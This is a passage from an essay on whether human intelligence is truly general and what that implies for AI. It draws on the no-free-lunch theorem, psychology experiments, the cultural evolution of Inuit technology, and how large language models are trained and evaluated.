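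Hassabis's argument about Turing machines is no better, because Watson's servers could also have run any program that fitted in their memory, and Watson was still narrow. Goldfeder and colleagues are right that a system's breadth depends on what it can learn with the time, memory and data it has, but people do well by that standard too. Their paper proposes that researchers stop aiming for AGI and instead measure how quickly a system acquires new skills, and Deep Blue could not acquire any.

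In 2026 The Decoder quoted LeCun as saying that real intelligence shows when someone solves a new problem without prior training. That is close to what Muehlhauser meant by cross-domain ability. LeCun and Hassabis disagree more about whether "general" is a good word for human ability than about what people can do.

### Three breakfasts and the no-free-lunch theorem

Both men referred to the no-free-lunch theorem. David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved versions of it for machine learning in the 1990s. According to the theorem, all learning methods are equally accurate on cases they have not seen, when accuracy is averaged over all possible problems with equal weight. For yes/no questions, that average is 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

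*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates this with an example about oatmeal. Every morning before breakfast, a learner predicts whether the oatmeal will be tasty (T) or not (N), knowing only how it was on earlier days. Over three days there are eight possible histories. The table gives the number of wrong predictions in each history for two learners. Both predict tasty on the first day. After that, the repeater predicts the previous day's result and the reverser predicts the opposite.

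| What happens | Repeater's errors | Reverser's errors |
|---|---|---|
| T T T | 0 | 2 |
| T T N | 1 | 1 |
| T N T | 2 | 0 |
| T N N | 1 | 1 |
| N T T | 2 | 2 |
| N T N | 3 | 1 |
| N N T | 2 | 2 |
| N N N | 1 | 3 |

All 128 possible learners for this problem have the same record. Each makes no errors in one history, one error in three, two errors in three and three errors in one, so it is wrong in 12 of its 24 predictions. After two tasty breakfasts, for example, the third is tasty in one history and not in the other, so either prediction is right once and wrong once. If all the histories are equally likely, the past contains no information about the next day.

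A learner that does better than chance in some of the eight histories must therefore do worse in others. The repeater is always right when every breakfast is tasty, and always wrong when the oatmeal alternates between bad and tasty, starting with bad. The same trade-off means that no person or machine can be good at every possible problem.

### Why some learners do well in many domains

The result changes if some histories are more likely than others. Suppose the oatmeal is the same as the day before on nine days out of ten, and the first day is equally likely to be good or bad. All eight histories are still possible, but the two in which nothing changes now have a combined probability of 81%. The repeater makes 0.7 errors on average over the three days, and the reverser makes 2.3.

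The world people live in is much more like the one with the steady cook. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, note that if every sequence of sky colours were equally likely, a thousand years of blue skies would give no reason to expect blue rather than green tomorrow. They prove that if simpler problems are more likely, some learning method can do better than chance. They call this result "extremely weak" because the advantage may be very small.

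In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) looked for evidence that real problems share this kind of simplicity. They tested for it with compression, because simple data has a description much shorter than itself and random data almost never does. At most about one in 500,000 random strings has a description 20 or more bits shorter than itself. They found that they could greatly compress the correct answers in many real datasets, so these datasets are very unlike the random ones that dominate the average in the theorem.

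They also tested whether the assumptions built into a learner designed for one domain are useful in others. They gave neural networks designed to recognise images tables of data on subjects such as clicks on advertisements and airline delays, with each column turned into a pixel. Neighbouring pixels were unrelated, but the networks still learned to predict well. Because the learned solutions were simple, the researchers could prove that most of this accuracy would carry over to new cases.

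This is good evidence that one set of expectations can help in many domains. But it doesn't fully answer Yampolskiy, because people had collected all these datasets, presumably in the hope of finding a pattern.

In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert warns against dismissing his theorem just because real problems are not all equally likely. He used equal weights as a mathematical tool and never claimed that they describe the real world. How well a method performs depends on how closely it fits the problems it is used on. If the cook alternated between two recipes, the reverser would win, even though that world is just as orderly as the steady cook's. A preference for simple patterns is also an assumption about the world, and the theorem cannot justify it. Yudkowsky's prior for lawful worlds is one such assumption, and it works as long as the world is lawful.

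The theorem therefore rules out universal ability, but a learner could still do well in many domains if its expectations match regularities that those domains share. The theorem does not establish whether people are such learners.

Both sides have claimed more for the theorem than it supports. Yampolskiy suggests that an AI system could escape it by containing many algorithms and choosing among them, but such a system is itself a learning method, so the theorem still applies. Wolpert imagines a scientist who tests several methods on unseen data and then uses the one that did worst. Averaged over all possible problems, she does as well as a colleague who uses the one that did best. Goldblum and colleagues show, however, that choosing the method that tests best works very well on real-world problems.

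Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem to argue that specialists will outperform generalists. They write that an AI that folds proteins should not also fold laundry, because a system with finite energy achieves more if it uses that energy on fewer tasks. This may be true, but it is a separate argument, since the theorem does not involve energy or any other limited resource. They also concede that learning several tasks together can improve performance when the tasks share an underlying structure.

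### A video game without familiar objects

If people rely on expectations that suit their world, they should do much worse when those expectations no longer help. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, tested this with a simple game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and monsters, picks up a key and takes it to a door. They made several versions that looked different but had the same layout and solution. A different group of 120 people played each version without being told the goal.

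| Version of the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain blocks replace the pictures of objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Pictures mislead, such as coins for monsters | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| As with empty space, and no two platforms look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
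| Decoy blocks hide where the objects are | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues masked together | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When the key and door were both shown as plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. But players lost even more time when they could not tell where the objects were. Knowing what a key is for helps, but expecting anything that stands out from its background to be worth a visit helps more.

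To check whether the altered versions were simply harder to see, Dubey and colleagues gave similar versions of a smaller game to a learning program that started without such knowledge. The program took about as long on most of them as on the original. It needed nearly twice as many actions only when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its type of neural network treats similar patterns as similar things.

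Human expectations can also be a handicap. In another small game, the researchers placed a robot near a princess and hid rewards in the empty space around them. All the human players went straight to the princess, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

The experiment leaves little doubt that people depend heavily on prior knowledge, but it is weaker evidence that this knowledge is inborn. People have to learn that keys open doors, and a single general learner with years of experience would also slow down if that experience became useless. The 20-minute average may be too low, because many players gave up on the hardest version and the researchers had to raise the payment from $1 to $2.25 to keep others playing.

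People did, however, finish the hardest version. In the smaller game, human players made about 3,000 key presses a minute. At that rate, 20 minutes of play comes to about 60,000 key presses, while the learning program needed about 4 million to finish the smaller game. The comparison is rough, because the players still knew how gravity works and what the arrow keys do, which the program had to discover. But it suggests that people learned much faster than the program even without their visual expectations.

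### Core knowledge and language

Dubey and colleagues noticed that the cues whose removal hurt players' performance most were those that children learn to use earliest. Infants expect objects to move as connected wholes by about two months, but take until about 18 months to recognise individual kinds of object quickly. The developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke has argued that the earliest of these expectations belong to a few separate systems of "core knowledge", which people share with many other animals. The best-studied systems deal with objects, other agents and their goals, number, and the shape of the surrounding space.

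Each of these systems is narrow. The spatial system, for example, records the lengths and directions of walls but not their colour. In *What Makes Us Smart?* (2003), Spelke proposed that people gained their broad abilities by learning to connect these systems through language. A sentence can contain words from different systems, so someone who can say "to the left of the blue wall" can combine a direction with a colour even if no inborn system does.

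An experiment by Linda Hermer and Spelke (1994) seemed to show this happening. A toddler watched an adult hide a toy in a corner of a small rectangular room, then lost her bearings while someone turned her round with her eyes covered. Diagonally opposite corners of such a room have the same shape, but one wall was blue, which made it possible to tell them apart. The toddlers still searched the correct corner and the one opposite about equally often, as rats had done in similar experiments, while adults went to the correct one. In a later study, adults who had to repeat a recording of speech during the task made the same mistake as the toddlers, which suggested that they needed words to find the toy.

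Other researchers then found that toddlers do use the blue wall if the room is larger. Some fish, which have no language, can also do this. So language is not necessary for combining colour with shape. It could still help people combine many other kinds of knowledge, and it lets them learn from each other. But the original experiment no longer shows that language is what joins the separate systems.

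### Dedicated and improvisational intelligence

The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby developed a broader theory of how specialised parts could make people versatile. In *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence* (2002), they distinguished dedicated intelligence, which solves a set of problems fixed in advance, from improvisational intelligence, which devises solutions to new ones. Bees building cells and Deep Blue playing chess are examples of dedicated intelligence, while a person who puts a honeycomb inside a dam is using improvisational intelligence.

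Cosmides and Tooby agree with Yudkowsky that people improvise far more than other animals. But they doubt that a learner with no specialised knowledge could improvise this way, because it would have too many possibilities to consider. They think people evolved many dedicated systems and then ways of using them together.

The best-known evidence for this view comes from a puzzle with four cards. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show E, K, 4 and 7. People have to say which cards they must turn over to check the rule "if there is an E on one side, there is a 4 on the other". The answer is E and 7, because only a card with an E and a number other than 4 would break the rule. Usually fewer than a quarter of people get it right. In another version, the cards describe four customers in a bar, one drinking beer, one drinking cola, one aged 25 and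 one aged 16, and the rule is that anyone who drinks beer must be over 18. Most people see at once that they should check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, although the logic is the same. Cosmides attributed the difference to a dedicated system for detecting cheats.

Critics offer the simpler explanation that people may have learned how to check permissions and rules, since everyone has years of practice with them. The puzzle shows that reasoning depends on its subject matter, but it can't show whether the specialised skill is inborn.

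A collection of dedicated systems also needs something to connect its parts, which is the problem Muehlhauser saw in the Kludge AI. Cosmides and Tooby answer that people can handle information that is true only in certain circumstances. A traveller might learn from one man that a river is safe to cross, but only in August. She has to remember the month and the source when she uses the fact. She also has to be able to imagine that the bridge has gone, and plan for it, without believing that it has. Mental machinery that tracks such limits would let the dedicated systems work on temporary, local or imaginary facts without filling her memory with false beliefs.

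This is a plausible account of how improvisation might work, but it brings the two views closer together, because machinery that can label any fact and pass it to any specialised system is itself general. Yudkowsky could call this machinery the single capacity he was looking for, and Cosmides and Tooby could reply that it would be useless without the specialised systems.

### Chess lessons and unrelated skills

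If people had one general ability that grew stronger with use, practice in one demanding subject should improve performance in others. Psychologists call this kind of improvement far transfer. Near transfer is improvement in a similar skill, as when practising the violin helps someone play the viola.

In *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (2017), Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet reviewed studies of whether chess lessons, music lessons or memory exercises improve unrelated abilities, such as mathematics, reading or reasoning. Some of the training initially appeared to help. Children who had chess lessons finished about a third of a standard deviation ahead of other children, enough to move an average pupil to about the 63rd percentile.

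But the size of the benefit depended on the comparison group. Many studies compared children who had chess lessons with children who got no new activity. The chess group may have done better because a new activity and an enthusiastic teacher motivated them more. In studies where the comparison group also got a new activity, the benefits were close to zero. Sala and Gobet found the same pattern for music and memory training, and concluded that far transfer is rare at best.

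People can become very good at one task without improving at a similar one. Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon (1980) trained a student who could at first remember about seven digits after hearing them once. After more than 230 hours of practice, he could remember nearly 80. He was a keen runner and had learned to group the digits into running times. When the researchers gave him letters instead, he remembered about six.

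People also often miss connections between domains, even connections they are able to use. Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak (1980) asked people how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays without harming the healthy tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Only about one person in ten thought of it. Other people first read a story about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along different roads. About three in ten of them solved the medical problem, and about three quarters did if someone told them that the story might help.

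People can carry an idea from one domain to another, but often only when someone points out the connection. They mostly learn each new domain afresh, and their earlier skills help only if the two domains have a good deal in common. This counts against an optimistic reading of the honeycomb dam example.

People could still have a general capacity to learn. A person could have used the same capacity to learn chess and then mathematics, without chess making it any stronger. Experiments on far transfer compare people before and after training, so they can show whether training strengthens the capacity but not whether it exists. The student with the running times had invented his own method for a task that no one had prepared him for.

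### Why test scores rise and fall together

Another common argument for a single capacity comes from IQ tests. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others. Later researchers have found the same pattern in almost every large set of mental tests, including tests as different as vocabulary and visual puzzles. The g factor summarises this pattern statistically as a single score, calculated from all the tests, that accounts for as much as possible of what they have in common. It often accounts for close to half of the differences between people's test scores.

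A single mechanism in the brain could produce g, but so could separate skills. Suppose there are only three skills, reading, calculating and visualising, and that people who are good at one are no more likely to be good at the others. Suppose also that there are three tests, each of which uses two of these skills equally.

| Test | Reading | Calculating | Visualising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic problems in words | yes | yes | no |
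| Assembling a shelf from instructions | yes | no | yes |
| Making a scale drawing | no | yes | yes |

Any two of these tests share one of their two skills, so their scores correlate at 0.5 (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none). A standard analysis would find a general factor that correlates at about 0.7 with every test, although no skill is part of all three. Godfrey Thomson, a critic of Spearman, made this kind of argument in 1916. Han van der Maas and colleagues (2006) offered another explanation, that separate abilities help each other develop. A child who reads well picks up more words and mathematics, so abilities that were unrelated at first become correlated as she grows up.

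The g factor also measures differences between people. If everyone had an equally good general capacity for learning, it would have no effect on the correlations, even if nobody could do a single test without it. The size of the g factor therefore can't prove or disprove that such a capacity exists. Chollet, in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, adds that IQ tests contain only tasks that people can do and understand. The g factor describes what those tasks have in common, so it doesn't measure how people would do at tasks outside that range.

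Brain studies provide more direct evidence. Difficult tasks of many kinds activate the same regions at the front and sides of the brain. Alexandra Woolgar, John Duncan and colleagues (2010) found that patients with more damage in these regions had lost more of their ability to solve unfamiliar problems, while damage elsewhere had much less effect. This suggests that many tasks depend on a shared mechanism, which could be a general problem-solver or a set of connections through which specialised parts of the brain exchange information.

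## The view that human breadth comes from culture

A third view is that human breadth comes mostly from what people learn from each other, whereas the one-capacity and many-skills views both place its source inside a single person's head. *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) starts from the fact that by about 5,000 years ago people lived in nearly every land habitat except Antarctica and some Pacific islands. No other land animal has spread so widely. Genetic differences between local populations played only a small part in this. The first people to reach the plains of northern Eurasia were tropical foragers, and to survive months at −20 °C they needed tailored clothes, solid shelters and knowledge of unfamiliar prey.

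Boyd and his co-authors doubt that anyone is clever enough to work out alone how to live in even one such place. In their account, each generation inherits tools and methods through teaching and imitation, improves a few slightly, and passes them on. After many generations, a group has techniques that none of its members could have invented in a lifetime.

### Winter on King William Island

Boyd and colleagues ask the reader to imagine being stranded in November on King William Island in the Canadian Arctic, where the winter months average between −25 and −35 °C. The Inuit of the region made parkas from caribou skins taken in autumn, when the fur has the right thickness. They sewed waterproof boots with needles that made holes narrower than the thread. There was no firewood, so they burned seal fat in stone lamps with moss wicks. To catch a seal, a hunter laid a bit of down over a breathing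 hole in the ice and stood still in the dark, sometimes for hours, until the down moved. These skills depend on each other, because the lamp needs seal fat and nobody can wait at a breathing hole without very warm clothes.

Sir John Franklin, an experienced Arctic traveller, sailed from Britain in 1845 with two ships and food for three years. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island, and when food ran short the crews tried to escape on foot. Boyd's blog post *Culture* recounts that all 129 men died, mainly of starvation and scurvy. The Central Inuit had been raising children in the region for at least 700 years. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903. He sought out the local Netsilik Inuit, learned from them how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and went on to complete the first voyage through the Northwest Passage.

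Franklin's men are the closest human comparison to a machine dropped in a lake. They are a better test in one respect, because unlike Watson they had hands. They couldn't feed themselves even though they also had tools and a large library on board.

The comparison with Amundsen is imperfect. He had only six men with him, while Franklin had more than a hundred, and even the Inuit, who lived in small groups, might have struggled to feed that many people in one place. Franklin's crews also had ship's stores to live on at first, so they probably had little reason to practise seal hunting during the two years that Boyd and colleagues credit them with. And Amundsen, who had grown up in Norway, learned enough of the Netsilik way of life in a couple of winters to survive by it, using an ability to learn that he already had when he arrived.

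A case from north-west Greenland avoids the problem of numbers. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed the older and more knowledgeable members of an isolated group, the Polar Inuit, who buried people's possessions with them. Explorers who wintered there in 1853 and 1861 reported that the group had no kayaks, bows or leisters, the three-pronged spears that other Inuit used for fishing. Without these tools they could not hunt caribou, and they caught few of the plentiful fish in the local streams. They remembered that the tools had existed, knew what a kayak was for and badly needed one, but in some forty years they failed to reinvent it. Around 1862 migrants from Baffin Island brought the tools back. The Polar Inuit adopted them immediately, and their population, which had been falling, began to grow.

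### Why copying alone doesn't help

Evolutionary models show that being able to copy doesn't make a species better off if copying merely saves effort. Suppose that a working skill provides 10 units of benefit and that figuring it out alone takes effort equal to 2, for a net benefit of 8. Copying takes no effort. While copiers are rare, they nearly always copy someone whose skill is up to date, so their net benefit is almost 10 and their numbers grow. Soon many of them are copying other copiers, and some of the skills they pick up are out of date because, for example, the herds have moved since anyone checked. When copied skills work only 80% of the time, copiers also get a net benefit of 8, and copying stops spreading, leaving the population no better off than it was before anyone copied.

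Copying also has to improve the stock of skills, and Boyd and colleagues describe how it can. People can work out the easy things for themselves and copy the hard ones. They can start from a teacher's bow and alter it slightly, which is much more likely to succeed than designing a bow from scratch. They can also compare teachers. A boy who sees that his uncle's bow shoots farther may copy its thickness, taper and the way its sinew is plaited, and he gets a better bow even if only the plaiting matters.

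The keel of the West Greenland kayak came about partly by accident. Hunters could not use guns from their kayaks because the boat veered off course while they picked up the gun and aimed. In 1824 a well-known hunter, Jens Reimer, tried trailing a line behind his kayak, which didn't work. He then fastened a wooden plate to the stern, copying the rudders on European ships. The plate was noisy and tended to come loose. Younger hunters made crude copies and, out of embarrassment, hid them below the waterline, where the plates turned out to hold the kayak steady. Others refined the design over the next fifty years. Nobody had planned the improvement that came from moving the plate underwater, but Reimer had taken a device from one type of boat and used it to solve a different problem on another.

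### Apes, children and useless steps

If culture explains human breadth, the difference between people and other apes should be largest in learning from others. Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave the same tests to more than 100 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and about 100 children aged two and a half. On physical problems, such as tracking a hidden reward or choosing a suitable tool, the children did about as well as the chimpanzees. On social problems, such as copying a solution or following a pointing finger, they succeeded about twice as often as the apes. If the children had a large general advantage, it should have appeared on the physical problems too.

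Frans de Waal and other primatologists objected that humans had tested both groups, so only the children were dealing with their own species. The children had also been talked to and taught for two years. And a general capacity might develop later, since children of that age can't yet do much of what makes adults versatile.

In puzzle-box experiments, an adult opens a box to get a reward and includes some actions that plainly do nothing. Chimpanzees who have watched mostly leave out the useless actions, while children in both Western countries and small-scale societies copy them all.

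The chimpanzees are more efficient here, but skipping steps that seem pointless would be dangerous when preparing bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* describes how thorough soaking and toasting make the root edible. A cook who skipped some of these steps would notice nothing wrong at dinner, but amounts of cyanide too small to taste can still do serious harm over the years. Women in Fiji follow taboos against eating certain sea creatures while pregnant or breastfeeding, which reduces fish poisoning when it is most dangerous. The women give quite different reasons for the same taboos.

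Copying customs without understanding them also preserves useless and harmful ones, as Boyd and colleagues acknowledge. A person who doesn't understand a custom has no easy way to tell whether it is useful.

### The wheel experiment

Boyd and three other researchers later tested in a laboratory whether a technique can improve without anyone understanding it. Students in Lille, France, tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The wheel had a movable weight on each of its four spokes. Placing the weights near the axle makes the wheel easier to spin, and an off-centre arrangement can give it a better start. Each student had five tries, then passed the last two settings and their results to the next student in a chain of five.

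In the 14 chains, the first students' final wheels had an average speed that would cover the track in about 29 seconds. For the fifth students, the time was about 25 seconds, and the best possible was a little over 23. After their tries, the students predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster. The first students averaged 4.6 correct answers and the fifth 4.5, so by this test the students' understanding had not improved, although the wheels had improved considerably.

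In another 14 chains the students also passed on a written theory, but their wheels improved no faster. Most of the theories were irrelevant or covered only one of the two effects. Students who inherited a theory about the weights' distance from the axle understood that effect better and the other one worse, apparently because they stopped trying wheels that would have revealed it.

Two other teams repeated the experiment and drew different conclusions. One, in Lyon, found that people who worked on the wheel came to understand it better even when they inherited nothing from earlier participants. Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, ran it with 90 people in Gothenburg and also graded the written theories. The theories improved over the first four people in a chain, and better theories were associated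 with faster wheels. Scores on the ten pairs were not related to theory quality or wheel speed. Högberg and colleagues concluded that the original test was flawed because participants had practised building wheels but were tested on comparing pictures of finished ones.

That is a serious criticism of the claim that understanding didn't grow, but it doesn't show that understanding made the wheels faster. Everyone after the first person in a Gothenburg chain inherited both a theory and some settings, and could have gained a better understanding and a faster wheel by copying them.

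The students in Lille didn't search blindly either. Four spokes with 12 positions each allow 20,736 possible wheels, and a chain had only 25 tries. The students favoured balanced wheels and wheels with the weight towards the top and front, and the Lille researchers accepted that these intuitions had sped up the improvement. The experiment shows that people can improve a device without a correct theory of it, though these students still needed some idea of where to look.

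### Pinker's case for invention

The psychologist Steven Pinker gives individual reasoning a much larger role. In *The Cognitive Niche* (2010), he argues that people succeed in so many habitats because they can reason about cause and effect. A plant's poison or an animal's armour changes only over many generations, whereas a person can quickly think of a way around it. Pinker writes that human techniques "arise by mental design", and people refine them within their own lifetimes. This is close to what Cosmides and Tooby call improvisational intelligence. Boyd and colleagues set out to answer Pinker's paper a year later.

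His example is an armadillo hunt among the Yanomamö of the Amazon. The hunters recognize an active burrow by the insects around its entrance, fill it with smoke from old termite nests and seal the other exits. Then they listen at the ground and dig. Once, after the hunters had dug several holes and found nothing, a man tied a knot in the end of a long vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it. The others heard the knot knocking underground and marked the place. He pulled the vine out and laid it along the ground to show where the burrow ran. They dug at the marked place and found the armadillo on the first attempt.

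Pinker doesn't deny that people inherit most of what they know. He describes language as a way to share discoveries with little effort, and cites data showing that men in foraging societies eat more than they bring home until they are 18 and hunt best at about 32. But someone has to make the discoveries first. People may also have to change the knowledge they inherit. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* makes this point against the wheel and manioc examples. Someone who has only memorised a procedure can keep using it while nothing changes, but if the usual material runs out, she has to know why each step was there before she can choose a substitute.

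Boyd and colleagues reply that understanding helps, even if it is quite rough. An Inuit man might copy the shape of his bow from the best bowyer in his village and the plaiting from the best hunter in the next one. His bow could be better than any earlier one, though he has invented nothing. A population that makes many small changes and keeps the successful ones can develop better tools than its cleverest member could alone.

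This reply works well when people have successful neighbours to copy and time for many trials. It works less well for the man with the vine, who needed an answer that day, or for Reimer, who had no neighbours who could shoot from a kayak. The Polar Inuit are just as difficult for Pinker's view, because they could reason about causes and still didn't succeed in forty years. The evidence suggests that people depend on both culture and reasoning, and that reasoning mostly makes small changes to a very large cultural inheritance.

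Culture can't fully explain the difference between humans and other animals. Boyd and colleagues note that chimpanzees raised among people do not become human. A learner needs some ability to take in the culture around it, and Boyd and colleagues think humans evolved a special ability to learn from others. In *The origins of human cumulative culture*, Migliano and Vinicius (2022) argue that the abilities behind cumulative culture evolved as adaptations to hunter-gatherer social life, in which people move often between camps and live and work with people who aren't their relatives.

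### Watson's inherited knowledge

Watson also had a large store of other people's knowledge. Its texts contained far more facts than any Netsilik hunter knew, and probably included descriptions of kayaks and snow houses. If such a store were enough to produce human breadth, Watson would have been able to pursue goals in more domains than any human.

Part of the explanation is that much of what people inherit isn't written down. An Inuit child learns to judge ice by walking on it with someone who already knows how. But a better library would not have helped Watson much, because Watson could do so little with the one it had. A hunter whose harpoon head breaks can make the next one thicker, see whether it holds, and show his daughter the version that did. Watson could only match a sentence about harpoons to a clue. It could not test a harpoon, detect an error in the sentence, or combine it with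 a sentence about whalebone to design something new. When Watson gave bad answers about medicine, IBM's engineers found and repaired the fault.

Muehlhauser's 2011 contrast now holds only in that people can test, repair and recombine what they inherit from their culture. A lone person is much less capable than his comparison implies, and most of us would be in trouble in a cold lake if nobody had taught us to swim. But Amundsen could join a society whose skills he lacked and learn them.

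### Large AI models as cultural technology

The AI models behind current chatbots learn from much more human writing than Watson had, and they can rework it instead of only retrieving it. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, argue that these models, like writing, print, libraries and markets, are a means for people to use what other people know, and that it is a mistake to see them as intelligent agents.

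Market prices are a useful comparison for large models. A baker who sees the price of flour go up learns that wheat is scarce without hearing about the drought that caused it. The price summarizes what thousands of farmers and traders know, but loses most of the detail. Similarly, a large model is a compressed, incomplete summary of the text and pictures people have produced. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application draws on thousands of earlier applicants and on the workers developers paid to rate the chatbot's answers.

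On this account, humans also act on a changing world, form new ideas about how it works, revise those ideas when the evidence goes against them, and set themselves new goals. Farrell and colleagues believe that imitation would be pointless if nobody innovated, a view close to Pinker's. They expect large models to be most accurate in situations common in their training data and least accurate in new ones, and they deny that more data and computing power will turn such models into agents. They allow that some future system might have the human abilities, since brains do, but they considered every system of early 2025 very far from having them.

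Much of this argument also applies to people. If Boyd and colleagues are right, a competent adult is largely a product of other people's knowledge and often can't explain why her methods work. A model's dependence on human writing therefore can't by itself show that it is a different kind of thing from a person. The difference has to lie in testing and revising, which a model can do in ways that a library catalogue or a market price cannot. With a suitable harness, a model can write a program for a task someone gives it, run the program, read the error message and correct the mistake.

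Farrell and colleagues could answer that the people and software around the model deserve much of the credit, since the user supplies the goal and the harness supplies the test. That is often true. But we still credit a surgeon with her skill when she works with instruments and staff she didn't provide, on a patient who chose to come to her.

The two sides are also partly talking about different things. *AI as Social Technology*, an essay that builds on the 2025 article, restates the mistake as thinking of large models as "self-motivated agents in the making". But a system without motives of its own can still reach many kinds of goals that people give it. If a model works out how to repair a type of pump that its training data didn't describe, it has reached a goal in a new domain, even though the goal came from the pump's owner.

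## Whether broad training gives AI models the same breadth

Farrell and colleagues deny that more data and computing power will turn large models into agents, but many of the people who build the models expect this to happen. They think breadth comes from highly varied experience and enough computation to learn from it. On this view, people are broad because they have spent decades dealing with many different things, and a machine with equally varied training could become just as broad.

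The best-known source for this view is "The Bitter Lesson" (2019), an essay by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Researchers had repeatedly built their own knowledge of chess, speech or vision into programs. These programs had some early success but then lost to programs that relied on search or learning and ran on faster computers. Sutton wanted AI agents "that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered".

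Deep Blue, one of his examples, fits the lesson only partly, because its search used about 8,000 features that people had chosen. AlphaZero fits much better, but it also shows that a general method with a huge amount of computation can still produce a narrow program, since its chess network learned from 44 million games, all of them chess. The argument for breadth therefore depends mostly on variety in the training data.

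DeepMind tested varied training on a modest scale in 2022 with Gato, a single neural network that learned 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning pictures and stacking blocks with a robot arm. Its predecessor MuZero had needed a separate network for each game. Gato reached at least half of an expert's score on more than 450 of its tasks. It learned mostly by imitating recorded examples. When the researchers gave it demonstrations of a few new tasks, its earlier training helped with some of them but not with the Atari game Boxing, which looked unlike anything in its training data.

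In "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025), Sutton and David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaZero, argued that imitating people can't take a system much beyond what people already know. They predicted that agents would gain "superhuman capabilities by learning predominantly from experience". These agents would learn continuously for months or years, with rewards based on measured effects, such as a student's exam results, instead of a rater's opinion. Their main example was DeepMind's AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal mathematical proofs and then generated around 100 million more by trial and error.

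People who hold this view disagree about whether human writing counts as the right kind of experience. Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that language models mimic people and don't learn from what happens while they are in use. The companies that build the models have mostly trained them on text first and then by trial and error.

### How a text predictor becomes an agent

A general-purpose model starts as a neural network full of random numbers, as AlphaZero did. During the first stage of training, the network receives a stretch of text and gives a probability to every word that might come next. Its penalty is

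penalty in bits = −log₂ (probability it gave to the actual next word)

Suppose the text is "The ice was a centimetre thick, so the skater" and the next word is "fell". A network that gave "fell" a probability of 50% gets a penalty of 1 bit, and one that gave it 1% gets 6.6 bits. Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce this penalty over trillions of words. Memorised phrases help with common sentences, but on a sentence nobody has written before, the network does better if it has learned something about ice and the weight of skaters.

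This stage supplies some of the background knowledge that Watson lacked when it answered "leg" to the clue about George Eyser. To predict text about bodies well, a network has to capture the fact that people usually have two legs and that missing one is unusual. It also learns about ice, cookery and chess using the same set of numbers, so it can combine its knowledge of these subjects, which the separate programs in Muehlhauser's Kludge AI could not do.

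A trained text predictor can also follow a new rule given in the prompt, the text a user gives it. OpenAI's researchers demonstrated this on a large scale with GPT-3 in 2020. If the prompt explains that each clue joins two postal abbreviations, gives "vain" with the answer "Virginia and Indiana", and then gives "mend", the most likely continuation is "Maine and North Dakota". The examples change what the network predicts next without changing any of its numbers. Watson would have needed this ability for "Decode the Postal Codes".

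Text prediction still gives a model little practice at reaching a goal through many steps. Developers provide that practice with reinforcement learning. The model makes, say, 16 attempts to repair a faulty program, and a checker runs each result. If four attempts work, training makes the steps in those four more likely. Over many tasks, the model learns to write out intermediate steps, check them and go back when one fails. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in 2025 that such training raised one model's score on a difficult school mathematics contest from 15.6% to 71%. Watson had learned only to bet and to choose clues in this way. The world-model theorem is relevant to models trained this way because it concerns agents that can reach goals with many steps.

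Finally, developers connect the model to tools through a harness. The model might write a command that runs a program, and the harness returns the result to the model as text. A model with tools can look up a measurement or simulate a harpoon before it answers, whereas Watson had no way to test what it read.

None of these steps makes the model learn permanently from its work. Its parameters usually stay fixed after training, as KataGo's did during a match. If it figures out a company's odd filing system on Monday, it will have to do so again on Tuesday unless the harness saved notes.

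### Chollet's measure of learning

Extensive training can produce skill, so a score obtained afterward is a poor measure of how well a system learns. Chollet therefore proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account its priors and practice. He thinks the two usual pictures of the mind, as a collection of special-purpose programs and as a blank slate, are both probably wrong. In his view, deep learning researchers adopted the blank-slate picture because their networks start out random.

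For a single task at a given level of skill, a simplified version of his formula is

efficiency = generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

All three quantities are shares of the information in the shortest program that performs the task well. Priors are the share the learner has at the start, and experience is the share it receives during practice. Generalisation difficulty is the share missing from a program that handles only the practice cases. The table applies the formula, using invented numbers, to three learners that learn to play a new card game equally well.

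| Learner | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program with a hand-written strategy | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Program that played millions of games | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| Person after one evening | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

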